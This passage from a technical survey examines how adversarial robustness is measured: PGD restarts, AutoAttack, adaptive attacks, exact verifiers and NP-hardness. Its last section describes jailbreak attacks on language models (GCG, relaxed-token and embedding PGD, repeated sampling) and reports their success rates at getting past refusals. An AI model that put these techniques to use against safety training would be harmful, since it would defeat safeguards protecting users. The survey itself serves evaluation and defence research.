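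Xiao and colleagues' network has a more severe form of this problem. Their defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A slight change to the image can alter which values survive, so the output jumps, and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the output at nearby points. FAB broke no images. Square Attack was the most effective single attack, leaving 20.44% accuracy, and the four attacks together left 18.50%.

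Restarts did help in this case. Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. The extra runs fooled the model on 60% of the images that had survived AutoAttack, so a single run evidently had a fair chance of succeeding on many of them. The 30 runs used up to 150,000 queries per image.

According to RobustBench, a further attack, designed for this defence, left only 0.16% accuracy on a different network that used it.

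### Adaptive attacks

An attack designed for one particular defence is called an adaptive attack. A person has to study how the defence works, find out why standard attacks fail on it and build something that gets around the obstacle. Two common techniques are:

- **Replacing the gradient.** If one component of a model has no useful gradient, the attacker runs it normally in the forward pass and substitutes a smooth approximation in the backward pass. The technical name is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).
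- **Transferring examples.** The attacker makes adversarial examples on a similar model with better gradients, then tries them on the defended one.

Croce and colleagues exclude three types of model from their leaderboard because no standard attack is reliable on them: models whose gradients are generally zero, models with random behaviour, and models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. AutoAttack also issues a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points below what the gradient-based attacks reach. They added this warning after the k-winners-take-all result.

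Models that satisfy the restrictions can still defeat a fixed test. The MeanSparse entry described earlier is one of three on RobustBench in which designers added a component to an existing robust network and the AutoAttack score went up:

| Added component | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the leading network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
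| MeanSparse, on another network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

The stronger attack was Auto-PGD with BPDA for the MeanSparse entries, and AutoAttack plus examples transferred from the original network for the Neural ODE entry. Each component seemed to add between 1.0 and 4.7 points of robust accuracy, but an adaptive attack took the model below the network it started from. The apparent gains came from making adversarial examples harder to search for. RobustBench flags the Neural ODE entry as potentially unreliable but not the MeanSparse entries, so the lack of a flag is weak evidence that an entry is reliable.

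Designers can't establish that a defence is robust just by running their own adaptive attack. Croce and colleagues cite 2020 work in which Tramèr and others broke several defences whose designers had already tested them with adaptive attacks. Croce and Hein found that papers attempting to follow the evaluation guidelines of Carlini and colleagues could still reach the wrong conclusion about robustness. The guidelines require judgement about each defence, and the person making that judgement usually wants the defence to work.

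On ordinary adversarially trained networks, AutoAttack seems to miss very few adversarial examples. Adding MultiTargeted to AutoAttack lowered accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.13 points on the eleven RobustBench entries that have both results. For one small network, a mathematical proof shows that at least 32.24% of test images are robust. AutoAttack measured 32.64%, so it missed adversarial examples on at most 0.40% of the images.

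### Where the leaderboard and reporting practice stand

The network with 73.71% robust accuracy still led the RobustBench table for CIFAR-10 in April 2026. It is very large, its training used 300 million synthetic images, and it labels 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. The best model in the 2020 audit had 59.53% robust accuracy at the same limit. The newest entries on the leaderboard dated from 2024, so it may no longer show the best result achieved.

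Papers now commonly report AutoAttack alongside PGD. Mahdi and colleagues (October 2025) report AutoAttack as their main result, and also run PGD with 40 steps and five restarts, and a 40-step attack on the margin loss. Other papers from 2025 and 2026 discussed earlier used three to five restarts. Five restarts seems ordinary, though this is based on only a handful of papers.

If all five fail on an image, the 95% upper limit on p is still 45%. The choice of loss can even change which training method looks best, as these results from Mahdi and colleagues for three CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture show:

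| Training method | PGD, 5 × 40 steps, cross-entropy | Margin loss, 40 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 48.17% | 48.36% | 45.83% |
| TRADES | 51.72% | 49.90% | 48.84% |
| MART | 52.71% | 48.84% | 47.22% |

MART scores one point higher than TRADES under PGD with restarts but 1.6 points lower under AutoAttack, so reporting only the first result would have led to the wrong choice of method. A single run on the margin loss is enough to rank TRADES higher, as AutoAttack does.

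Mahdi and colleagues also used 20-step PGD on the test images to choose which snapshot of each network to keep. This favours snapshots on which PGD happens to do badly, so the PGD figures could make the networks look slightly more robust than they are. The effect should be similar for all the training methods.

### A recent claim: classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

Zou, Zhao and colleagues (June 2026) reported in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* that an unusual way of training an image classifier made PGD much less effective. The network picks a label, partly at random, and receives a reward if the label is right. Training took 2,000 passes through the data instead of 100, or about 300 minutes instead of 20 on one GPU.

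The paper's main result compares two small CIFAR-10 networks of the same design under 250 steps of ℓ2 PGD. Accuracy was 5.00% for the network trained in the ordinary way and 55.77% for the one trained with reinforcement learning. The ℓ2 limit on the perturbation was 7.0, which is 14 times the standard limit and enough to change every value in the image by about 32 pixel levels. The paper doesn't mention restarts.

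Their further tests show that the gap is mostly due to masking, as they largely acknowledge. They made adversarial examples on the ordinary network and tried them on the reinforcement-learned one, whose accuracy fell to 8.29%. These examples were within the limit, but PGD run directly on that network had found no adversarial examples for nearly half of the test images.

Their ℓ∞ results lead to the same conclusion without requiring a new attack. With a limit of 16/255 on each value, no change to a CIFAR-10 image can have an ℓ2 length above 3.48, so every change allowed by that limit is also allowed by an ℓ2 limit of 3.5. The reinforcement-learned network kept 4.18% accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD at 16/255. Its true robust accuracy at an ℓ2 limit of 3.5 therefore can't be higher than 4.18%, assuming that both tests used the same network. Accuracy under the ℓ2 attack had been 65.52%.

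Zou and colleagues also investigated why PGD struggled. On the ordinary network, successive gradients pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. On the reinforcement-learned network, it was about −0.2, so each step tended to undo part of the one before. Auto-PGD halves its step when progress stalls, which should help with this problem. With Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, the reinforcement-learned network was ahead by only 1.3 points, 16.71% to 15.42%. After all four parts of AutoAttack, it was ahead by 0.4 points.

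Zou and colleagues' second claim is better supported. When they combined each training method with adversarial training, the reinforcement-learned model kept 32.41% accuracy after all four parts of AutoAttack, compared with 19.55% for the other model. Under ℓ∞ PGD at the standard limit, the figures were 38.49% and 25.08%. Gradient masking alone is unlikely to explain an advantage that persists under a change of norm and a black-box search.

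There are still two reasons for caution. The first is that Square Attack seems to have lowered accuracy on the combined network by a further 3.0 points, well above the 0.2 points that trigger AutoAttack's warning. This assumes that the columns in the AutoAttack results are running totals, which they appear to be, since the figures for the second and third parts are identical for every network. The second reason is that an adaptive attack could lower accuracy further.

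The baseline was also weak. Both versions trained on one-step FGSM examples with a limit of 3/255, much smaller than the 8/255 used in the ℓ∞ test. Mahdi and colleagues got 45.83% under AutoAttack using standard adversarial training with ten-step PGD at 8/255, though on a different and larger network. Zou and colleagues did not test whether reinforcement learning adds anything to adversarial training of that strength.

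## Evidence from exact solvers and complexity theory

Stronger attacks can only tighten the upper bound on a model's robust accuracy. An exact verifier can find the true value, at least for a small network, which shows how many adversarial examples PGD missed. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) was the first paper to determine the exact robust accuracy of MNIST classifiers under an ℓ∞ limit. Its largest MNIST classifier had more than 4,000 units, compared with 200 in earlier exact work.

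### Turning a network into a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer program is a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Given enough time, a solver either finds values that satisfy every constraint or proves that none exist.

Most of the constraints in the search for an adversarial example are linear. An ℓ∞ limit gives each pixel a lowest and a highest allowed value, and each layer of the network computes weighted sums. The attack succeeds if a particular wrong label scores higher than the correct one, which is also a linear inequality. The nonlinear part is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.

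Let h be the unit's input and r its output, and suppose h can be anywhere from l, which is negative, to u, which is positive. Tjeng and colleagues add a switch, a, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off:

r ≥ 0

r ≥ h

r ≤ u · a

r ≤ h − l · (1 − a)

a = 0 or 1

If a is 0, the first and third constraints force r to be 0. If a is 1, the second and fourth force r to equal h. Any solution therefore matches what the network computes, and its pixel values form an adversarial example.

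A network with k switches has 2^k possible settings, but the solver rarely has to try them all. It first lets every switch take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem an ordinary linear program. This relaxed version is quick to solve but allows outputs the network can't produce. With l = −0.2 and u = 1, for example, a unit with an input of 0 could output up to 0.17 instead of 0. If the relaxed version has no solution, the image is robust. Otherwise the solver picks a switch, sets it to 0 in one copy of the problem and 1 in another, and repeats the process on each copy, a method called branch and bound.

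### Why stable units make the problem solvable

A unit needs a switch only if its input can change sign within the perturbation limit. Suppose the input is h = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.4, and the original pixel values are x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2. With ε = 0.1, h stays between 0.1 and 0.7, so the unit is always on and r = h. With ε = 0.2, h ranges from −0.2 to 1, so the unit needs a switch.

A unit is stable if it is always on or always off. To identify stable units, Tjeng and colleagues first calculate rough bounds on each unit's input. They then spend more computation tightening a bound only if that might show the unit is stable. They also drop any label that can never have the highest score.

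One of the networks had 4,804 ReLUs, and an average of 121 per image needed a binary variable. Those variables have about 10^36 possible settings, but the solver finished without branching for more than 95% of images. It took an average of 3.5 seconds per image.

This network was trained with a certified method, which minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. A network with the same architecture trained on PGD examples instead had 546 unstable units per image, and the solver took 136 seconds. So the solver's running time depends on how the network was trained as well as on its size.

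### How many adversarial examples PGD missed

Tjeng and colleagues trained or obtained four networks with this architecture, each produced by certified training at a different perturbation limit. For all four, the solver determined whether an adversarial example exists within the limit for each of the 10,000 test images. The first three columns after the limit give the share of test images that each network gets wrong.

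| Limit ε | No attack | PGD | Exact | Correctly classified but breakable | Share of breakable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 2.49% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 6.45% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 14.39% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 22.85% | 43% |

The last column leaves out images that the network already mislabels, since those count as PGD successes without any perturbation. At ε = 0.1, PGD missed 27 of 249 breakable images. The error in measured accuracy was only 0.27 percentage points because so few images were breakable. At ε = 0.4, PGD missed 976 of 2,285, and the error was almost ten percentage points.

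Tjeng and colleagues don't state how many restarts this PGD attack used, so we can't tell whether too few restarts caused these misses. They mention a single random start only for a separate analysis of the misses. Even if the table also shows single runs, we can't predict the effect of restarts from it, because that depends on how the single-run success probability varies across the breakable images.

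Other networks in the same tests had similar gaps. On a small, fully connected MNIST network trained on PGD examples, PGD missed 12% of the breakable images at ε = 0.1. On a residual network for CIFAR-10 at the standard limit of 8/255, it missed between 18% and 23%. That figure is a range because the solver ran out of time on 0.31% of the test images.

For the PGD-trained network that took the solver 136 seconds per image, PGD could have missed anywhere from 3% to 50% of the breakable images, a range too wide to be useful. On 0.11% of all test images, the solver found an adversarial example where PGD had failed, but it left another 3% undecided.

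Verifying the full MNIST test set took about 10 hours on eight processors for the networks that were easiest to verify. At 136 seconds per image, it would take about 16 days, even with a 20-minute limit on each solve. The choice of solver also made a difference. With GLPK, a free solver, the search on the ε = 0.1 network ran out of time on many images and proved an error of only 3.50%, less than the 4.11% PGD had shown. An exact method that stops early can therefore find fewer adversarial examples than PGD.

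### Where the missed examples lie

The solver can also find the smallest change to an image that makes the network misclassify it. Tjeng and colleagues grouped the vulnerable images by the size of this change and attacked each one with PGD from one random start. PGD nearly always succeeded when the smallest change was well below ε, but its success rate dropped sharply as the size approached ε.

Adversarial examples of this kind barely count as errors. If the closest one is 0.098 from the original input and the limit is 0.1, shrinking any allowed perturbation by slightly more than 0.002 per pixel restores the correct label.

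A small successful region would not stop PGD on a linear model, because every run with enough steps ends at the most damaging corner of the allowed set. Deep networks have many loss peaks, which Mądry and colleagues found to be similar in height. If the highest peak is barely high enough to cause a misclassification, a run that ends at a slightly lower one fails. When the closest adversarial example is well inside the perturbation limit, most peaks are probably high enough for the attack to succeed.

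PGD also did worse on the networks trained for larger limits, even among images whose closest adversarial example was equally far away and well inside both limits. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a designer could exploit the effect of distance to make a network look robust under PGD when it is not, by training it so that its adversarial examples lie just inside the limit.

PGD can miss a successful attack even with ten restarts. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation* (2018) gives an example with a handwritten eight and a perturbation limit of 0.1. After ten restarts of 200 steps, the network still classified the most damaging image PGD had found as an eight, but an exhaustive search found an image within the limit that the network classified as a two. This is a single image chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

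### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

The main test of current verifiers is an annual competition, VNN-COMP. In 2025, eight teams competed on 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 results cover 13 tools and 30 benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Each benchmark consists of properties to prove or refute, such as "no change within 1/255 alters this image's label". An input that violates a property is called a counterexample. For an image classifier, this is usually an adversarial example.

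α,β-CROWN won in 2026, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 properties in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proved and 1,182 refuted by counterexample. It mostly uses bound propagation rather than giving the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver. Bound propagation encloses the output of each layer between linear functions of the input, which gives a guaranteed lower limit on the correct label's margin. If the limit is above zero, the image is robust. Otherwise, the tool splits the problem into cases, as in branch and bound, and a GPU can process many cases at once. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN also uses mixed-integer programming. The runner-up, Vibecheck, combines similar techniques, and its developers built it in two months using the coding agent Claude Code.

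Several tools search for counterexamples before or while attempting a proof. The n2v toolbox includes a PGD search, NNV first tests a fixed number of sample inputs, and Agate runs an attack in parallel with its bound calculations. A quick search makes sense because a single counterexample disproves the property.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs PGD and then tries bound propagation without splitting, so all its counterexamples come from PGD. The table compares it with α,β-CROWN on eight benchmarks to show how well this approach works.

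| Benchmark | Counterexamples from PGD | Counterexamples from α,β-CROWN | Properties settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images | 33 | 33 | 160 of 200 |
| Tiny ImageNet images | 35 | 38 | 177 of 200 |
| Small MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 networks | 126 | 127 | 152 of 180 |
| Certified image classifiers | 11 | 11 | 38 of 60 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 38 | 47 | 186 of 186 |
| Power-grid control | 0 | 6 | 68 of 69 |
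| Logic puzzles | 34 | 50 | 100 of 100 |
| Planted counterexamples | 0 | 45 | 59 of 60 |

On the four sets of image classifiers, PGD found 205 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 209. The gap is much smaller than in Tjeng and colleagues' tests, but the comparison is also weaker. α,β-CROWN left 113 of these 640 properties undecided, and some of them may have counterexamples that neither tool found. Its developers also don't say how it found its counterexamples. If many came from an attack, the comparison is partly between one attack and another.

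The aircraft networks allow a cleaner comparison, because α,β-CROWN settled every property. PGD missed nine of the 47 counterexamples (19%) even though these networks have only five inputs, so a low-dimensional space isn't necessarily easy for PGD to search.

Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) found no such gap for a wireless communication system. *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* checked 600 properties of networks that compress an image, transmit it and classify the result. The verifiers were about as good as PGD at finding violations, and they also proved 263 properties.

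### Counterexamples chosen to defeat PGD

*SoundnessBench* (2024) planted counterexamples in networks to test whether verifiers claim to prove false properties. It trained the networks to mislabel particular inputs, attacked the networks with strong methods, and kept only the planted inputs that every attack missed. Of the 26 networks, 22 had at least seven such counterexamples. Most were very close to the decision boundary, much like the examples that PGD missed on MNIST.

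In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples on this benchmark, while SuperSimple found none. The n2v toolbox, which also uses PGD, found 14. These results show that adversarial examples can exist where gradient attacks almost never succeed. They can't be used to estimate how often that happens in ordinary networks, because the designers created these examples to be hard for gradient attacks to find. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed the benchmark, so it may suit their tool.

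Two other benchmarks are more informative about ordinary networks, because their designers used PGD to select the properties without planting anything.

The first tests networks that predict how to run a power grid. Its designers adjusted the allowed changes and the safety thresholds until a simple PGD attack failed. α,β-CROWN then found violations of six of the 69 properties, proved 62 and left one undecided. PGD had therefore missed violations in about 9% of the 68 settled cases.

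The second benchmark used a far more thorough search, on two small vision transformers for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 1/255. It excluded every image that PGD could break with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps, along with those that a basic verifier could easily prove robust, and sampled 200 from the rest.

No tool in 2026 found an adversarial example for any of those 200 images. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them robust. ACT, another tool, reported proofs for all 200, but that result needs independent confirmation because ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. For at least the 123 images, then, all 1,000 restarts failed because there was no adversarial example to find. The other 77 are less certain, and the limit was so small that the result is a poor guide to attacks at 8/255.

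### What verifiers can settle today

Verifiers can now measure robust accuracy quite precisely on some CIFAR-10 networks at the standard limit. Ladner and colleagues describe a seven-layer network made with certified training. α,β-CROWN checked all 10,000 test images on this network, with up to 1,000 seconds for each. It proved 35.49% of the images robust and ran out of time on another 1.34%, so the true robust accuracy is between 35.49% and 36.83%.

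That precision comes with low accuracy, as the network labels only 57.19% of unaltered images correctly. The RobustBench leader has far higher clean and robust accuracy, but its reported robust accuracy is only an upper bound. Certified training doesn't guarantee a precise answer. On a wider network trained for a limit of 2/255, α,β-CROWN timed out on 14.33% of images.

Solvers can sometimes verify large networks. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. However, some of those properties allow changes to only one pixel, which leaves far fewer possibilities to check than allowing changes to every pixel.

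A proof is also only as reliable as the software that produces it. In 2026, the organisers marked 94 answers from NeuralSAT and 955 from Agate as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Agate's developer traced many of its flagged answers to a last-minute bug. Rounding can also matter when an input is very close to the decision boundary, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the network runs on rounded numbers. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but a claim that none exists is harder to check. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can verify.

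### Why exact checking is NP-hard

The logic puzzles in the competition come from a standard proof technique. A 3-SAT problem has a list of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, such as "A or not B or C". Solving it means deciding whether any assignment of the variables makes every clause true. 3-SAT is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. A fast method for finding adversarial examples in every ReLU network could also solve 3-SAT.

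Ladner and colleagues describe how the benchmark encodes each puzzle as a network with one hidden layer. The version below uses the same number of hidden units but turns the puzzle directly into a search for an adversarial example. Each variable is an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and each clause involves three different variables.

- For the clause "A or not B or C", one unit computes ReLU(1 − A − (1 − B) − C). When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.
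- For each variable x, two units compute ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.5). This is the distance from x to 0 or 1, whichever is closer.

Let the correct label's margin be the sum of all these terms minus 0.5. Every variable in the original input is 0.5, and ε is also 0.5, so the attacker can set the variables to any combination of values from 0 to 1. With v variables, the original margin is (v − 1)/2, and the network classifies the original input correctly.

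An assignment that makes every clause true reduces every term to zero. The margin is then −0.5, so the assignment is an adversarial example. If no such assignment exists, the margin never falls below 0.5. In that case, rounding each input to 0 or 1 leaves at least one clause false. If that clause's three variables were at distances d₁, d₂ and d₃ from their rounded values, its term was at least 1 − d₁ − d₂ − d₃ before rounding. The distance terms add at least d₁ + d₂ + d₃, so the sum is at least 1.

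An adversarial example therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. This makes the general problem NP-hard, even with one hidden layer.

### Approximate answers and local optima

Approximating the lowest possible margin is also hard. In the network above, that margin is −0.5 if the puzzle has a solution and at least 0.5 if it doesn't. A method that always estimated it with an error below 0.5 would distinguish the two cases and so solve 3-SAT. Allowing a larger fixed error doesn't make the problem easier, because the gap can be widened to match. For example, multiplying the output weights and the constant by 100 makes it 100 times wider.

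The same network shows how PGD can get stuck. An assignment that makes exactly one clause false has a margin of 0.5. Slightly changing one of that clause's variables lowers the clause's term but raises the distance term by the same amount, and changing any other variable raises the margin. No small change lowers the margin, so a run that reaches this point can fail there even if another assignment solves the puzzle. In the competition, SuperSimple's PGD search solved 34 of the 50 solvable puzzles, although the benchmark's networks have two outputs, which makes their loss surface somewhat different.

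Even finding a point where projected gradient descent can make no further progress can be hard in the worst case. In *The Complexity of Gradient Descent*, Fearnley, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) proved that, even for smooth functions of just two variables on a square, this problem is as hard as any in the class PPAD ∩ PLS, for which researchers have found no polynomial-time algorithm. The result applies when the required precision is extremely high. An attacker doesn't need that precision, because a run can succeed long before it converges, and convergence doesn't guarantee success.

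### From the worst case to trained networks

NP-hardness means that no method can check every network quickly, unless P = NP. It doesn't mean that a typical trained network is hard to check, or that its adversarial examples are hard to find. The proof relies on weights chosen to represent a logic puzzle, and there is no obvious reason why training on images would produce such weights. Even these puzzles were manageable at the sizes used in the competition, where four tools solved all 100, with up to 100 variables and about 100 seconds for each.

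Verification time is also a poor measure of how hard an attack is. The competition benchmark Relusplitter rewrites networks so that they compute the same function with more unstable units. SuperSimple's PGD search still found all 24 counterexamples, but its bound propagation proved only 28 of the 96 true properties. α,β-CROWN proved all 96 by splitting into cases.

NP-hardness also does not protect a model from attack. An undefended image classifier belongs to the general class of networks covered by the hardness result, and PGD usually finds an adversarial example for it within a few steps.

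## Evidence from language and vision-language models

PGD needs an input that it can change by small amounts in any direction, and text doesn't allow that. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. Nothing lies between two tokens, so an attacker can't move a word 1% of the way towards another.

Inside the model, though, each token becomes a list of continuous values called an embedding, and the loss has a gradient with respect to those values. An attacker with full access to the model can therefore run PGD directly on the embeddings, on weighted mixtures of tokens that are later rounded to real text, or, if the model accepts images, on an image's pixels.

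### Attacks through the image

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and writes an answer. Pixel values are continuous, so PGD works as it does on an image classifier, except that the loss sums the cross-entropy over every token of the correct answer.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B with 100-step Auto-PGD and an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Their weaker attack ran once against one correct answer. Their stronger attack used several accepted answers, dropped the images on which it had already succeeded, and attacked the rest again with more precise arithmetic. The table gives average accuracy on four question-answering datasets, with 500 images from each.

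| Image-processing part of the model | No attack | Single run | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (CLIP) | 54.6% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained (FARE) | 48.5% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| Adversarially trained at much larger scale | 51.9% | 32.5% | 25.9% |
| The same, with adversarial training of the language part too | 49.4% | 34.0% | 30.2% |

The single run overstated accuracy by between 3.8 and 12.5 points. It also understated the benefit of the extra training in the last row, which raised accuracy by 1.5 points under the single run and 4.3 under the stronger attack. The stronger attack changed the labels and the arithmetic as well as adding runs, so these figures don't isolate the effect of random restarts.

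Making the model write one particular caption took far more steps. Malik and colleagues used 10,000 steps per attempt and tested only 25 images with three captions each. These attempts required 750,000 forward-backward passes in total, 15 times as many as a single 100-step run on 500 images. With the standard image encoder, nearly every attempt succeeded.

Some newer models also convert images into discrete tokens. PGD can still be used against them because the attacker controls the pixels and the rounding happens inside the model. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) runs 100-step Auto-PGD on such models by replacing the gradient of the rounding step, as some adaptive attacks do.

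### Relaxed tokens and rounding

An attacker's text input must consist of discrete tokens. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) relaxes this constraint by giving each position in the text a list of weights, one per token in the vocabulary. The weights can't be negative and must sum to 1, so each list is a point in the probability simplex. Real tokens are the corners of the simplex, where one token has all the weight.

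A gradient step usually breaks these rules, so the attack projects the weights back to the nearest allowed list. It subtracts the same number ψ from every weight and sets any negative results to zero:

w_i = max(s_i − ψ, 0)

Here s_i is the weight after the gradient step, and ψ is the value that makes the new weights sum to 1. With a vocabulary of three tokens and weights of 0.9, 0.4 and −0.1 after the step, ψ is 0.15 and the projected weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0, so the third token drops out. In one example, Geisler and colleagues' attack reduced the number of possible tokens per position from about 65,000 to about ten.

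The attack must eventually round each list of weights to a single token, normally the one with the largest weight, and this can make a successful attack fail. Suppose each embedding is one number, 0 for token A and 1 for token B, and the model errs only when its input is between 0.4 and 0.6. A mixture of 45% A and 55% B has the value 0.55, so the attack succeeds. Rounding turns the mixture into B, which has the value 1, and the attack fails.

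Geisler and colleagues deal with this in two ways. A second projection limits how widely the weight can be spread across tokens, measured by the Gini index, 1 − Σw_i². The index is 0 when all the weight is on one token and 0.375 for weights of 0.75 and 0.25. A limit of 0.32 would push those weights to 0.8 and 0.2. The attack also rounds the weights to actual text after every step, tests that text, and keeps the best one found so far. If it doesn't find a better one for a while, the search restarts from the best text instead of a random point.

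The usual alternative is discrete search. The best-known version, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the gradient only to shortlist replacements for single tokens, then tests many candidates with forward passes. Geisler and colleagues compared the two on Vicuna 7B, using 100 requests that the model is supposed to refuse:

| Attack | Success after 60 seconds per request | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|
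| PGD on relaxed tokens | 87% | 28.2 |
| Discrete search (GCG) | 83% | 0.3 |
| Earlier relaxation method (GBDA) | 40% | 29.3 |

The first two methods differ by only four requests, too few to rank them, and Geisler and colleagues had tuned PGD on 50 of the same requests. They claim that PGD is faster, reaching the same results in as little as a tenth of the time. Fast steps can't be the whole explanation, because the earlier relaxation method was just as fast per step and did much worse.

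The large gap in steps per second is roughly what the number of passes per step predicts. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) puts the compute for one discrete step with 128 candidates at about 131 forward passes, three of them for the gradient. A relaxed PGD step takes one forward-backward pass and another forward pass to test the rounded text, which is equivalent to roughly three to four forward passes. Geisler and colleagues appear to have used 256 candidates, so their discrete step should take 65 to 86 times as much compute as a relaxed one. The measured ratio of steps per second was about 94. PGD reached success at most about ten times faster, so a relaxed step achieves much less than a discrete one.

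Rounding can also fail completely. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) optimised an embedding to stall a reasoning model, then replaced it with the nearest real token, and the attack's loss rose sharply. The loss also rose sharply at every point tested on the line between two independently optimised embeddings. The nearest token was often too far from the optimised embedding for the attack to work.

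Results for relaxed tokens vary a lot between models. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tested three process reward models, which score the steps of a solution to a maths problem. On the most vulnerable one, 100 added tokens raised the average score from 0.237 to 0.954. On a second model, the score rose only from 0.287 to 0.352 at best. On the third, it fell from 0.658 to 0.437.

A sequence of real tokens may be impossible to type. If a model's tokenizer always turns "input" into one token, no text will produce "in" followed directly by "put". *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a testing toolbox, checked 750,000 candidates from 3,000 runs of discrete search. Existing filters had missed impossible sequences in 94% of the runs, although such sequences made up only about 2% of candidates. Unless they are filtered out, an attack's reported successes can include some that no user could reproduce.

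### Changes to embeddings

An attacker who changes the embeddings directly does not have to round them to tokens. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) ran both this kind of PGD and discrete search on the same three models, though the two tests used slightly different subsets of the same requests.

| Model | Embedding PGD, 10 steps | Discrete search | Successes per second, PGD | Successes per second, discrete |
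|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.6% | 5.0% | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 72.1% | 49.4% | about 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Llama-2-7B | 49.3% | 17.2% | 0.36 | 0.02 |

PGD had roughly 6 to 18 times as many successes per second as discrete search. Some of the discrete successes were also not due to the search, since random tokens succeeded on 5.9% of requests for Qwen2.5-3B and 8.1% for Llama-2-7B.

More steps raised the success rate, but each added step helped less. On Qwen3-4B, one step succeeded on 12.6% of requests, five steps on 32.4% and ten on 35.6%. Successes per second fell from 0.65 to 0.33 and then 0.18. An attacker with a large pool of requests would therefore get the most successes in a given time by taking one step on each. Longer runs are still needed to evaluate which requests can be broken. Starting the one-step attack from a random point made no clear difference on any of the three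 models.

These figures are hard to translate into risk, because an ordinary user can send only text. A successful embedding attack may exploit a weakness that no text input can trigger. If the perturbation limit is small, a failed attack doesn't rule out a text attack, because swapping one word can move an embedding much further than the limit allows, and the search may never have covered any other text.

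Embedding attacks are more clearly useful in adversarial training, where discrete search would take too long. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) trained GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, against ten-step PGD with perturbations limited to 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length. *SecPO* (2026) compared five and ten steps when training Llama 3.1 8B to ignore instructions hidden in its input, and ten steps gave a more robust model in all three arrangements tested. Training against embedding attacks still takes a lot of compute. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces it by running the search on a pruned copy of the model.

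### One attempt or many

A language model usually picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities, so the same input can succeed once and fail the next time. The average and the worst case can therefore differ even for a single input. If an input succeeds 10% of the time, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one of 50 answers is a success, by the same formula as for restarts.

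Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, measured the difference on 100 requests. These are their results for discrete search, as scored by an automatic judge:

| Model | One answer | Any of 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B with an added defence | 3% | 12% |
| Llama 2 7B with extra safety training | 6% | 37% |

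Gemma looks more robust than Llama 3.1 with one answer per request and less robust with 50, but with 100 requests, neither gap is large enough to be sure which model is more robust. If each answer from Gemma had a 25% chance of success on every request, 50 answers would have produced at least one success on practically all requests. They did so on 73%, so the chance must vary widely between requests, as p does between images.

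Repeated sampling also raises the success rate without any search. Beyer and colleagues sent unmodified requests to Llama 3.1 8B. The share of requests with at least one answer judged successful rose from 12% with one answer per request to 31% with ten, 56% with 100 and 71% with 1,000. From ten answers onwards, each tenfold increase removed only about a third of the remaining failures.

When an attack samples an answer at every step, its success rate can rise with more steps even if its inputs never get better, so it is easy to mistake extra attempts for a better search. Beyer and colleagues saved the input from each step of five attacks and tested those inputs separately. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request consistently improved on their first input.

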